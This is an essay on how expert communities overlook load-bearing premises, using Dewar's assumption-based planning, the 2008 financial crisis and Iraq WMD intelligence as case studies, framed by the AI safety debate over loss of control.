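# How expert communities miss load-bearing premises, and whether the AI safety debate does too

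## What makes a premise load-bearing

Experts can argue hard over one question while all of them rely on a premise that nobody has tested. If that premise is false, their conclusion is unsupported, however careful the rest of their work was. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to the designers' model. They understood the theory but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

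The AI safety debate is about whether advanced AI systems could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and what developers and governments should do about it. Computer scientists, philosophers, forecasters, AI companies and government institutes take part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from both camps, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of such warnings. Much of the argument concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control, because safety measures might restrain a misaligned system, though researchers dispute whether they could restrain a very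 capable one. Developers and users can also want different things, so a system aligned with its developers may refuse a user's instruction. The debate centres on loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the international report.

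### Dewar's definitions

The term "load-bearing" comes from James Dewar, a mathematician at RAND, an American policy research institute. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), he dates the method of that name to 1987, when he and Morlie Levin were working on a long-range planning problem for the US Army. Planners who use the method look for the assumptions behind an existing plan and prepare for the important ones to fail.

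*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), the RAND report that first set out the method, defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies an organization's operations or plans. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. A planner who uses the statement "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is making an assumption, even though it looks like a fact, because somebody inferred the number from indirect measurements. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes in the plan. Dewar renamed these assumptions load-bearing in his 2002 book. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period the plan covers, since without a time limit every assumption would be vulnerable.

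"Important" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Army had put a great deal of energy and money into preparing to fight alongside allies, but it would operate the same way if it had to fight a war alone, so the premise that it would have allies was not load-bearing. The premise that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the whole concept depended on them.

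Dewar illustrates the terms "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" with the example of someone planning a Friday dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan fails if the guest is not free, so the guest's availability is load-bearing. That premise is very vulnerable for a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The planner may never think about another premise, that the guest likes the seafood the restaurant serves. An allergy would ruin the evening, but the planner could have learned of it by asking when inviting the guest.

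The seafood premise is implicit. Planners leave implicit assumptions out of a plan, sometimes because they haven't noticed them and sometimes because they would rather not raise them. For example, planners in the Army, Dewar and Levin's client, preferred not to raise their assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, and left it unwritten. After reading the Army's draft doctrine and interviewing the people who wrote it, Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They printed a sample of these and later judged that only the implicit ones in it were arguably load-bearing. This is weak evidence about plans in general, because it covers one plan and the judges had invented the method, but it suggests that a written list of assumptions is a poor guide to what a plan depends on.

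Dewar had organizations and their plans in mind, but the same test works on arguments and forecasts. A premise is load-bearing if its failure would greatly change the conclusion or the plan. A premise is vulnerable if it has a real chance of being or becoming false. A premise is shared if all the main sides of a debate accept it.

### Contested questions, cruxes and safe background

The premises people argue about most may not be load-bearing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work in 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to find out what divided them. People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects, but neither group expected to change its mind much about the risk of catastrophe, whatever those effects turned out to be.

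A crux is a point on which two sides disagree and which could change their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, gives the example of two people who disagree about school uniforms. They look for a second statement that one believes and the other rejects, perhaps that uniforms blur the differences between rich and poor pupils. CFAR calls this statement a double crux if either person would change their mind about uniforms on learning they were wrong about it. Both people's views depend on a double crux, so looking for one can uncover load-bearing premises, but only those in dispute. Each person goes through the premises their own view depends on and picks out those the other is likely to dispute, which leaves out any premise they both accept, even if much depends on it.

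By the end of the 2023 project, for example, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. But the two groups nearly agreed, at 88% and 90%, on the chance that by 2100 AI would beat humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. That forecast therefore could not be a crux between them, and a project about disagreement gave neither side much reason to challenge it, whether or not it was correct.

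Some premises need no checking even though everything depends on them. Dewar's example is that the sun will rise tomorrow. A serious plan contains dozens or hundreds of unwritten assumptions, most of them either this safe or inconsequential. The dangerous ones are hard to find partly because there are so many harmless ones.

### The cost of treating a premise as certain

Let C be a conclusion and A a premise behind it. Write P(C|A) for the probability of C if A holds, and P(C|not A) for its probability if A fails. Both are conditional forecasts, that is, forecasts of what happens if some premise holds or fails. Probability theory ties them together:

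P(C) = P(C|A)P(A) + P(C|not A)P(not A)

An analyst who treats A as certain reports P(C|A) as though it were P(C). To find the size of the mistake, replace P(A) by 1 − P(not A) and subtract:

P(C|A) − P(C) = P(not A) × [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)]

The overstatement is the premise's vulnerability multiplied by its load. P(not A) measures the vulnerability, and the difference in the brackets measures the load, which is how much the conclusion changes if the premise is false.

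Suppose a conclusion is 0.9 likely if the premise holds and 0.2 likely if it fails, and the premise has a 0.3 chance of being false. Then P(C) is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.69. The analyst who never questioned the premise says 0.90 and is out by 0.21. Change either factor and the error almost vanishes:

| Kind of premise | Chance it is false | C if it holds | C if it fails | P(C) | Overstatement |
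|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing and vulnerable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Load-bearing but safe | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8993 | 0.0007 |
| Vulnerable, with little load | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.015 |

Dewar and colleagues used a rough version of this product in 1993. They advise cutting the lowest-risk assumptions when a list gets too long, and they define risk as roughly an assumption's importance times its probability of failure.

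In practice, P(C|not A) is the hardest number to estimate, because people who have always taken A for granted have usually not thought about what would happen if it were false. The load can also be negative, which means that C is more likely if A is false. Treating A as certain then makes C look less likely than it is. If C is a disaster, underestimating its probability is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

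### Very small risks

Ord and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound, which is itself a premise. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

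The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, but they also examine an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had calculated that the chance of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that calculation had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they were calculating.

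The safety case had a flaw, because it relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that survivors in a dangerous universe would see the same record, since nobody would be left to observe the other outcome. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the premise failed. The premise was less load-bearing than it might have been, but nobody could have known that before someone did the analysis.

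Extra uncertainty can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Some doubt always remains, because any argument could be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this but note that a second, independent argument shrinks the doubt. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, has three arguments in sequence, each covering the case where the one before fails. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk still rises to about one in ten million.

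The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which its proponents admit is close to guesswork. The method is therefore better at showing that a tiny probability cannot be trusted than at supplying the right one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster. A probability that small makes sense only as a forecast conditional on the physics being right.

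How far this applies to AI depends on whose forecast is used. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If the forecast is 20%, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed changes almost nothing, so only premises with a sizeable chance of failing matter. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is more sensitive to such errors. If, for illustration, their reasoning has a 5% chance of being badly wrong and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 0.6%, five times their figure. The sceptics may already have allowed for this, but the published median does not show whether they did.

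### Three ways to miss a premise

An unstated premise never enters the calculation, so P(A) is 1 by default. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the firm's plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. He was surprised, and agreed that a couple of downturns were worth thinking through, but the market turned before the company had properly done so.

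Other premises are settled, meaning that they are or once were written down, but people have stopped testing them. Dewar and colleagues write of judgments that have "ossified" into facts, and expect the worst disruptions to come from them. When a plan works, its assumptions become part of procedure and habit, and eventually nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them. Rank can also keep premises from being tested. In a passage of US joint doctrine that Marshall quotes in *Joint Force Quarterly*, subordinate commanders are told to treat the assumptions of higher headquarters as true unless there is proof to the contrary. Under the same doctrine, they are also supposed to challenge assumptions that look unrealistic, which is hard for a subordinate to do.

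A premise can also be stated and open to question but still underweighted, because people underestimate the chance that it will fail. Writing down assumptions does not fix this. For decades US Army planners assumed that large American forces would be stationed in Europe, and they could name several ways for that to end, such as an invasion, a European request to leave, or a change in American opinion. The Soviet threat might also disappear. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible possibility, and that anyone shortening the list by likelihood might well have crossed it off.

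## House prices and the financial crisis of 2008

American house prices peaked in mid-2006 and then fell across the country. Mortgage losses spread to the banks, and in September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Two groups of experts had been looking for trouble beforehand. Mortgage analysts on Wall Street knew that a fall in house prices would ruin many of the securities they covered, but they thought a fall very unlikely and gave too little weight to the premise that prices would hold. Macroeconomists were warning of a different crisis, a flight from the dollar, and most of them assumed, without saying so, that the big American and European banks were sound.

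### Lehman's five scenarios

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a poor credit record. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' payments. The bonds were divided into layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest-rated tranche first and reached the top-rated tranche, AAA, only after wiping out all the others. The lower tranches often made up more than 20% of a subprime pool. If lenders recovered half the value of each foreclosed loan, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before AAA investors lost any money.

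In August 2005 Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu, analysts at Lehman, forecast the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reprint the figures. The last column here multiplies each loss by its probability:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
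|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% | 0.210 |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% | 0.480 |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.800 |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.665 |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.855 |

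The products add up to an expected loss of 6.0%. Earlier subprime pools had typically lost between 1% and 6%, and at that level even the lower-rated tranches made money. The analysts knew that the pessimistic scenario would lead to write-offs of the lowest tranches and that a meltdown would cause heavy losses on all but the highest-rated ones.

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012 analysts at JPMorgan were forecasting total losses of about 22% on similar pools. Lehman's meltdown figure of 17.1% was therefore about five points too low, but changing it to 22% and keeping the same probabilities raises the expected loss only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

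The probability mattered far more. Suppose the analysts had thought a meltdown likelier and had scaled down the other four scenarios in proportion:

| Chance of a meltdown | Expected loss | Chance of write-offs in the lowest tranches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Lehman's figure) | 6.0% | 20% |
| 25% | 8.3% | 37% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 58% |

Raising the probability of a meltdown by ten percentage points adds about 1.2 percentage points to the expected loss. At a 50% probability, the expected loss is slightly larger than the loss in Lehman's pessimistic scenario. The 5% probability given to a meltdown mattered even more to buyers of AAA bonds, because only a meltdown threatened those bonds.

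Data that anyone could have looked up in 2005 suggest that the 5% probability Lehman's analysts gave to a fall in house prices was too low. The crash alone doesn't prove this, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. A widely circulated calculation by the economist Robert Shiller showed that house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's analysts nevertheless gave a 30% probability to growth of at least 8% a year. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, started from similar data. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini saw that real prices had grown by 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7% a year since, and concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend. (The two growth rates alone imply a fall closer to 25%.) Paulson made $15 billion by betting against subprime bonds.

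The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics website Econlib, was bewildered that experts could work out how much the bonds would lose if house prices fell, but were wrong about where prices were heading. He thought the first question was hard and the second easy. Patri Friedman replied in a comment that Caplan had the two the wrong way round. Calculating losses for a given path of prices is routine modelling, whereas the path itself depends on the whole economy. Friedman's view fits the evidence better. It also suggests that careful work on the easier part of a conditional forecast can make the whole forecast look more reliable than it is.

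### What analysts at other banks wrote

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, read what analysts at JPMorgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman had written about subprime loans from 2004 to 2006. They refer to the banks only by letter. To sort out what the analysts had got wrong, they split the growth in foreclosures into two factors:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

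Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, which conditional forecasts address. The second is how prices change over time, which is what the premise is about. Gerardi and colleagues found that the banks' analysts understood the first factor well but were badly wrong about the second.

Analysts at "Bank C", for example, compared cities in April 2006. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by only 6% since the borrowers took out their loans, 20% of loans were delinquent. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%, the figure was 2%. Anyone who extended the bank's estimated curve to a 20% fall in prices would have predicted a delinquency rate of 35% and losses of 4% after two years. The actual figures for a comparable set of loans were 39% and 4.27%.

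The same analysts were slow to accept that prices were falling. In monthly updates from December 2006 on, they reported signs of stabilization, then "tentative" and later "continued" stabilization. In September 2007 they said the market was near its bottom, but their November update began with "UGLY!"

Analysts at "Bank A" stated the premise in December 2005, writing that "the risk of a national decline of home prices appears remote" because national prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. They knew of regional falls, but each had come with a deep regional recession, and few economists were predicting a recession. Their confidence about house prices therefore depended on a second forecast, about the economy, which could also be wrong. An analyst at "Bank D" expected prices to "rust but not bust". Only analysts at "Bank E" objected to the historical argument. They pointed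 out that it held only for prices not adjusted for inflation, and that real prices had fallen many times.

Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies that rated the bonds, underestimated how much depended on the premise about house prices. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which prices fell 30% for half the houses in a pool and 10% for the other half, which was close to what happened. It projected lifetime losses of only 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade bonds. Bank A's analysts ran the same scenario, got more than twice that loss, and said the agency was greatly understating the risk. Both institutions remained optimistic about subprime bonds. Bank A's mistake was to underestimate the chance that the premise would prove false.

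The analysts did have little data on how subprime loans performed when house prices fell, because hardly any such loans existed before 1998 and prices had risen almost everywhere since. In June 2005 Bank A's analysts declined to project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5% a year, though by December they were doing so. To test what could have been known, Gerardi and colleagues fitted a standard model to Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, then entered the house prices that followed. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004 and 63% among those who bought in 2005. A forecaster who knew future house prices would therefore have been somewhat too optimistic, but would still have predicted a wave of foreclosures.

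Lehman's analysts listed the meltdown in a table and gave it a probability, but did not discuss its consequences. None of the reports that Gerardi and colleagues found connected all the parts of the story, although most of those parts had been published by the end of 2005.

### Two groups of analysts in one bank

The bonds that did the most damage came from a second round of packaging. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, combined 90 to 100 lower-rated tranches from different subprime pools and issued new bonds against them, again with an AAA tranche near the top. Investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA bonds that came directly from private mortgage pools in 2006. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA bonds from that year's subprime CDOs.

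Separate teams had analysed the two products. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could test how a fall in prices would affect all the borrowers at once. CDO analysts looked at how far the lower-rated tranches had lost value together in the past. House prices had not fallen nationally in that period, and large numbers of tranches had never failed at the same time, so the CDO analysts treated their failures as mostly unrelated. Their calculations had no input for a national fall in prices. The mortgage analysts had stated the possibility of such a fall but given it too little weight, while the CDO analysts had assumed, without saying so, that it would not happen.

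At UBS the two kinds of analysis contradicted each other. Its mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower-rated tranches, while the bank was creating and buying CDOs made up of such tranches. By June 2008 UBS had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages. Foote and colleagues don't know why the mortgage analysts failed to warn others at the bank. They suggest that people who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened.

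### Mistaken beliefs, or bad incentives?

Foote and colleagues blame the crisis on overoptimistic beliefs about house prices. If prices were going to keep rising, it made sense to lend to people with poor credit, because the house would cover the debt. Others doubt that analysts' reports show what anyone believed.

The economist Deborah Lucas, commenting on the work of Gerardi and colleagues, called such reports a sales tool. Stock analysts recommend selling far less often than stocks fall, and a mortgage analyst who forecast a housing crash would in effect have told clients to sell the bank's own products. Lucas thought that many investors had recognized the danger and taken the risk deliberately. She pointed to the extra interest that investors demanded on risky debt, which by 2004 had dropped to less than half its historical average even as the amount of such debt grew. In the same discussion,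 Charles Schultze blamed the way bankers were paid. A banker who can expect bonuses in four or five good years, and will miss only one or two when the market falls, has little reason to worry about a downturn.

If Lucas is right, the 5% was partly a marketing figure, and better reasoning about house prices would not have changed it. Losses within the industry count against her view. Citigroup lost $42.9 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion, and both owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds that collapsed. Foote and colleagues also cite research finding that managers who worked on mortgage securities were no less likely than other people to buy houses at the peak. Bonuses can explain why people gamble with their employer's money, but not why they buy overpriced houses themselves. Jan Hatzius, another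 participant in the discussion, recalled that most market analysts he had talked to refused to believe that American house prices could fall at all.

Another explanation is that investors had poor information. Foote and colleagues reply that investors could get monthly data on every loan in a pool, and that sellers labelled the loans for which they hadn't checked the borrower's income. But the data may still have been poor. A commenter on Caplan's post cited a 2010 study of loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Lenders could sell loans above that score more easily, and the borrowers just above it defaulted more, which suggests that lenders had checked them less carefully. Gerardi and colleagues themselves found that borrowers had taken on more debt relative to the value of their homes, in ways that investors could not easily see.

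Worse lending probably increased the losses, but it can't account for most of them. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. Nicholas Souleles, the other invited commentator, added that bad lending and optimism about prices are compatible explanations. The riskier the loans were known to be, the more a lender had to count on rising prices to make them worthwhile.

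### The crisis that economists expected

While the analysts were studying mortgages, macroeconomists were worrying that the United States was buying far more from the rest of the world than it sold. Its current-account deficit, which is roughly that gap, peaked at 6.5% of national income in 2006. Foreigners covered it by lending to Americans and buying American assets, and the central banks of China and other Asian countries were among the largest buyers.

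A survey published in 2010 by VoxEU, an economics website, divides participants in the debate over the US current account deficit into alarmists and optimists. The alarmists, among them Lawrence Summers, Timothy Geithner, Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, feared that foreigners would stop lending. The dollar would then collapse, perhaps by more than 30%, interest rates would jump, and output would fall. The optimists thought the arrangement suited both sides and could last. Michael Dooley, David Folkerts-Landau and Peter Garber argued that Asian countries gained from it as exporters, and others thought the deficit was partly an artefact of bad accounting. The two camps argued for years over whether foreigners would keep lending, but neither camp's case, as the survey describes it, depended on whether the banks that handled the money could survive a bad year.

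Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, admitted the mistake in October 2008, in a passage that *Linked Dangers Foretold* (2008) reprints. Nearly everyone from Nouriel Roubini to Summers and Geithner, he wrote, had been "expecting a very different financial crisis", in which capital would flee the United States, and the falling dollar and rising interest rates would stop construction and investment. DeLong made a possible exception only for Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve. Arnold Kling, a critic of DeLong's from the other side of politics, wrote in Econlib's *Why I Was Wrong* (2008) that he had missed the crisis for some of the same reasons. Their agreement is some evidence that the missing premise was shared.

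DeLong gave those reasons in a November 2008 list, which he later reposted as *Clueless DeLong Was Clueless About What Was Coming in 2007 and 2008*. He had thought that house prices might well fall halfway back to normal, but he had not expected the banks to be holding so much of the risk. They were supposed to package their loans and sell them to investors who could absorb the losses. Instead, they had kept a large part of these packaged loans or bought them from one another. He also had not expected the panic to spread from mortgages to every risky asset, or the banks to have no plan for raising new capital.

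His list suggests that the soundness of the banks was more load-bearing than house prices. Writing for Equitable Growth, a research centre, DeLong points out that housing construction slowed from late 2005 into 2008, but exports and business investment made up the difference, so employment held up. The economy could survive a housing slump as long as the banks were sound. DeLong traces the belief that the banks were sound to Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, who trusted the executives of the largest banks to protect their banks out of self-interest.

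DeLong had also counted on the Federal Reserve as a safeguard. He recalls in Equitable Growth's *What I Saw and Did Not See About the Macroeconomic Situation* that he had assumed it would exceed its legal powers with little hesitation if necessary to prevent a collapse, a premise he later marked "WRONG".

### What the trade figures left out

The historian Adam Tooze explains the oversight by the way economists counted. In INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he argues that international macroeconomists treated flows of money as a reflection of trade. Apart from minor items, the two are tied together by definition:

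current-account deficit = capital flowing in − capital flowing out

The equation is always true, but it covers only the difference between the money flowing in and the money flowing out. Suppose a German bank borrows $100 billion from American lenders and spends it on American mortgage bonds. The loan takes $100 billion out of the United States and the purchase brings $100 billion back. The deficit doesn't change, so an economist who watches only the deficit misses both transactions. But the German bank now owns bonds that may lose their value, and it owes dollars to lenders who may refuse to renew the loan.

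European banks did this on a very large scale. Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018), a review of Tooze's book *Crashed*, gives his figures for 2007. European banks had claims of $2.6 trillion on the American banking system, and American banks had claims of $1.6 trillion on the Europeans. The net difference was $1 trillion, but a total of $4.2 trillion in claims could go wrong. This exposure wasn't visible in the trade figures, since the United States ran only a modest deficit with the eurozone. China controlled its exchange rate and capital flows, so it fitted the economists' national accounts well, and Tooze thinks this is one reason they watched it so closely.

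His account also explains why the dollar rose, whereas the predicted crisis would have made it fall. China did not sell. Lending between banks collapsed, and frightened investors everywhere bought the safest asset they knew, American government bonds, for which they needed dollars. European banks also needed dollars to repay their dollar loans. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks, which passed them on to their own banks. This remedy would have been useless in a flight from the dollar, because nobody would have wanted dollars.

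Some figures on gross flows were available at the time. Brad Setser, a former US Treasury economist, shows in the Council on Foreign Relations paper *Three Sudden Stops and Surge* that foreign purchases of American corporate bonds reached 5% of national income in early 2007. Most of these were mortgage bonds. Many economists, including those at the International Monetary Fund, took the purchases as good news because they seemed to show that risk was leaving the American financial system. Few realized that many of the buyers were European banks with large dollar businesses, or investment vehicles that American banks had set up. These economists had evidence about the banks, but they interpreted it using the premise it should have made them question.

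### How close the dollar came to a crisis

Setser, who had been one of the alarmists, thinks critics dismiss their warnings too easily. In CFR's *The (almost) dollar crisis of 2007* he argues that private investors did abandon the United States. In the twelve months to the end of 2006, they bought about $200 billion more in long-term American assets than they sold. They then switched to selling about $350 billion more than they bought, which left a gap of close to a trillion dollars between the trade deficit and the private money available to finance it. The dollar fell against the euro.

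Foreign governments filled the gap. As the American economy slowed, private investors moved their money to emerging economies, where net inflows rose from about $200 billion in 2006 to $600 billion in 2007, according to CFR's *2007 all over again*. Those countries' central banks bought the incoming dollars and invested them in American assets. Setser was already describing the problem in November 2007, when the financial journalist Felix Salmon quoted him as saying that the United States had suffered a "sudden stop", the economists' term for an abrupt loss of foreign finance. Salon's *A "scary graph" terrorizes the econoblogosphere* (2007) reported on the chart behind the claim that same month.

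Setser acknowledges that the figures allow another reading. Central banks may have bought so heavily that they pushed up prices and drove private investors away, so that there was never a gap to fill. He thinks the fall of the dollar counts against this. His argument makes the alarmists' fear look reasonable, but their forecast was still wrong. He concedes that he and Roubini underestimated how much foreign central banks would lend, that Dooley and his co-authors were right about it, and that the system broke down in New York and London first. He also corrects DeLong's picture of a whole profession worried about the wrong danger, saying that after 2005 Roubini worried mainly about housing and the financial sector.

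Setser also thinks the two dangers were connected. He argues that without the central banks' purchases, the retreat of private investors would have forced Americans to cut their borrowing before so much risk had built up in the banks. Economists still disagreed about this in 2010. In VoxEU's survey, most thought that cheap foreign money had helped to inflate the housing bubble, but a few considered the trade imbalances the main cause of the crisis and some considered them irrelevant.

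Tooze also concedes that the alarmists' warnings may have helped to prevent the crisis they feared. Because officials took the danger of a Chinese sell-off seriously, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson was willing to accept almost any political damage to reassure Beijing. China held large amounts of debt from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government rescued in September 2008, and Setser joked that they were "too Chinese to fail". Paulson's reassurances were what Dewar calls a shaping action, a step that makes a premise more likely to hold. If they worked, the alarmists deserve more credit than the outcome suggests, though nobody can say whether China would otherwise have sold.

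## Intelligence on Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

Lehman's analysts had at least written down a scenario in which house prices fell. American intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq still had banned weapons, and in twelve years they did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed them, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. Israeli intelligence officers had similarly relied on an unchecked premise before the 1973 war. In 2022, American and British intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many analysts assumed that Russia would then win quickly.

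### How a hypothesis about Iraq became a presumption

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and said it would not lift economic sanctions until Iraq did. UN inspectors worked in Iraq until 1998, when Saddam stopped cooperating. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded, its intelligence agencies gave the government a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again, and probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade.

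All of these judgments were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and ordered the destruction of his chemical and biological stocks around then. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. In the letter that opens its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission blames poor information, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption.

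The agencies had good reasons for their original hypothesis. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors, and could not account for stocks it had declared. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a far larger programme than any intelligence service had suspected. The WMD Commission therefore does not fault the hypothesis, but objects that it "hardened into a presumption" over the following years.

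For most of that time the agencies were frank about how little they knew. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, and admitted they could not tell whether it had started. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards restarting the programme. They were less careful about Saddam's intentions. In a 1993 Estimate they explicitly assumed that he would not fully comply with the UN resolutions. They then stopped testing this assumption, which made it a settled premise.

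The same Estimate called the sanctions "Saddam's Achilles' heel", which might have led analysts to ask whether he would disarm to escape them. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he did disarm for that reason. He wanted the sanctions lifted before he resumed work on weapons of mass destruction, but he also wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons, so he obstructed the inspectors even when he had nothing to hide. Probably only six or seven officials knew he had decided to halt the programmes. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

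Some analysts did consider the idea. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the WMD Commission that analysts had discussed whether Saddam might be acting out of pride, or bluffing to deter his enemies. They rejected both explanations because they thought a disarmed Saddam would have no reason to hold anything back from the inspectors. The senior intelligence officer for the region said the idea was so far from analysts' view of Iraq that it would have been hard to publish even as an exercise.

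### Evidence that could only confirm

By 2002 analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no banned weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not restarting its nuclear programme. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. Intelligence officers assumed these people were repeating the official Iraqi line and did not think their information worth passing on. Analysts therefore had little chance of seeing the kind of evidence that might have changed their minds.

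Analysts also took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. An informant had described trucks carrying mobile biological laboratories in and out of a site, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA mentioned that UN inspectors had spent years looking for the laboratories without success, and took this to mean that the laboratories were well hidden.

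A failed search cannot make it more likely that the laboratories exist. The probability that they exist, as an analyst sees it before a search, is a weighted average of the probability after a failed search and the probability after a successful one. A successful search would raise it to 1, so a failed search has to lower it, if only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts out 80% sure that the laboratories exist, and that the searches are independent of one another and never produce a false alarm:

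| Chance that one search finds existing laboratories | Confidence after one failed search | Confidence after five failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 24% |
| 20% | 76% | 57% |
| 5% | 79% | 76% |

In 2002 there was reason to think the Iraqis were very good at hiding things. An analyst who thought so could reasonably learn little from a failed search, but should still have become less confident that the laboratories existed. The inference in the CIA memorandum, that years of failed searches suggest the laboratories are well hidden, is valid only if the laboratories exist, and the CIA had stopped treating their existence as an open question.

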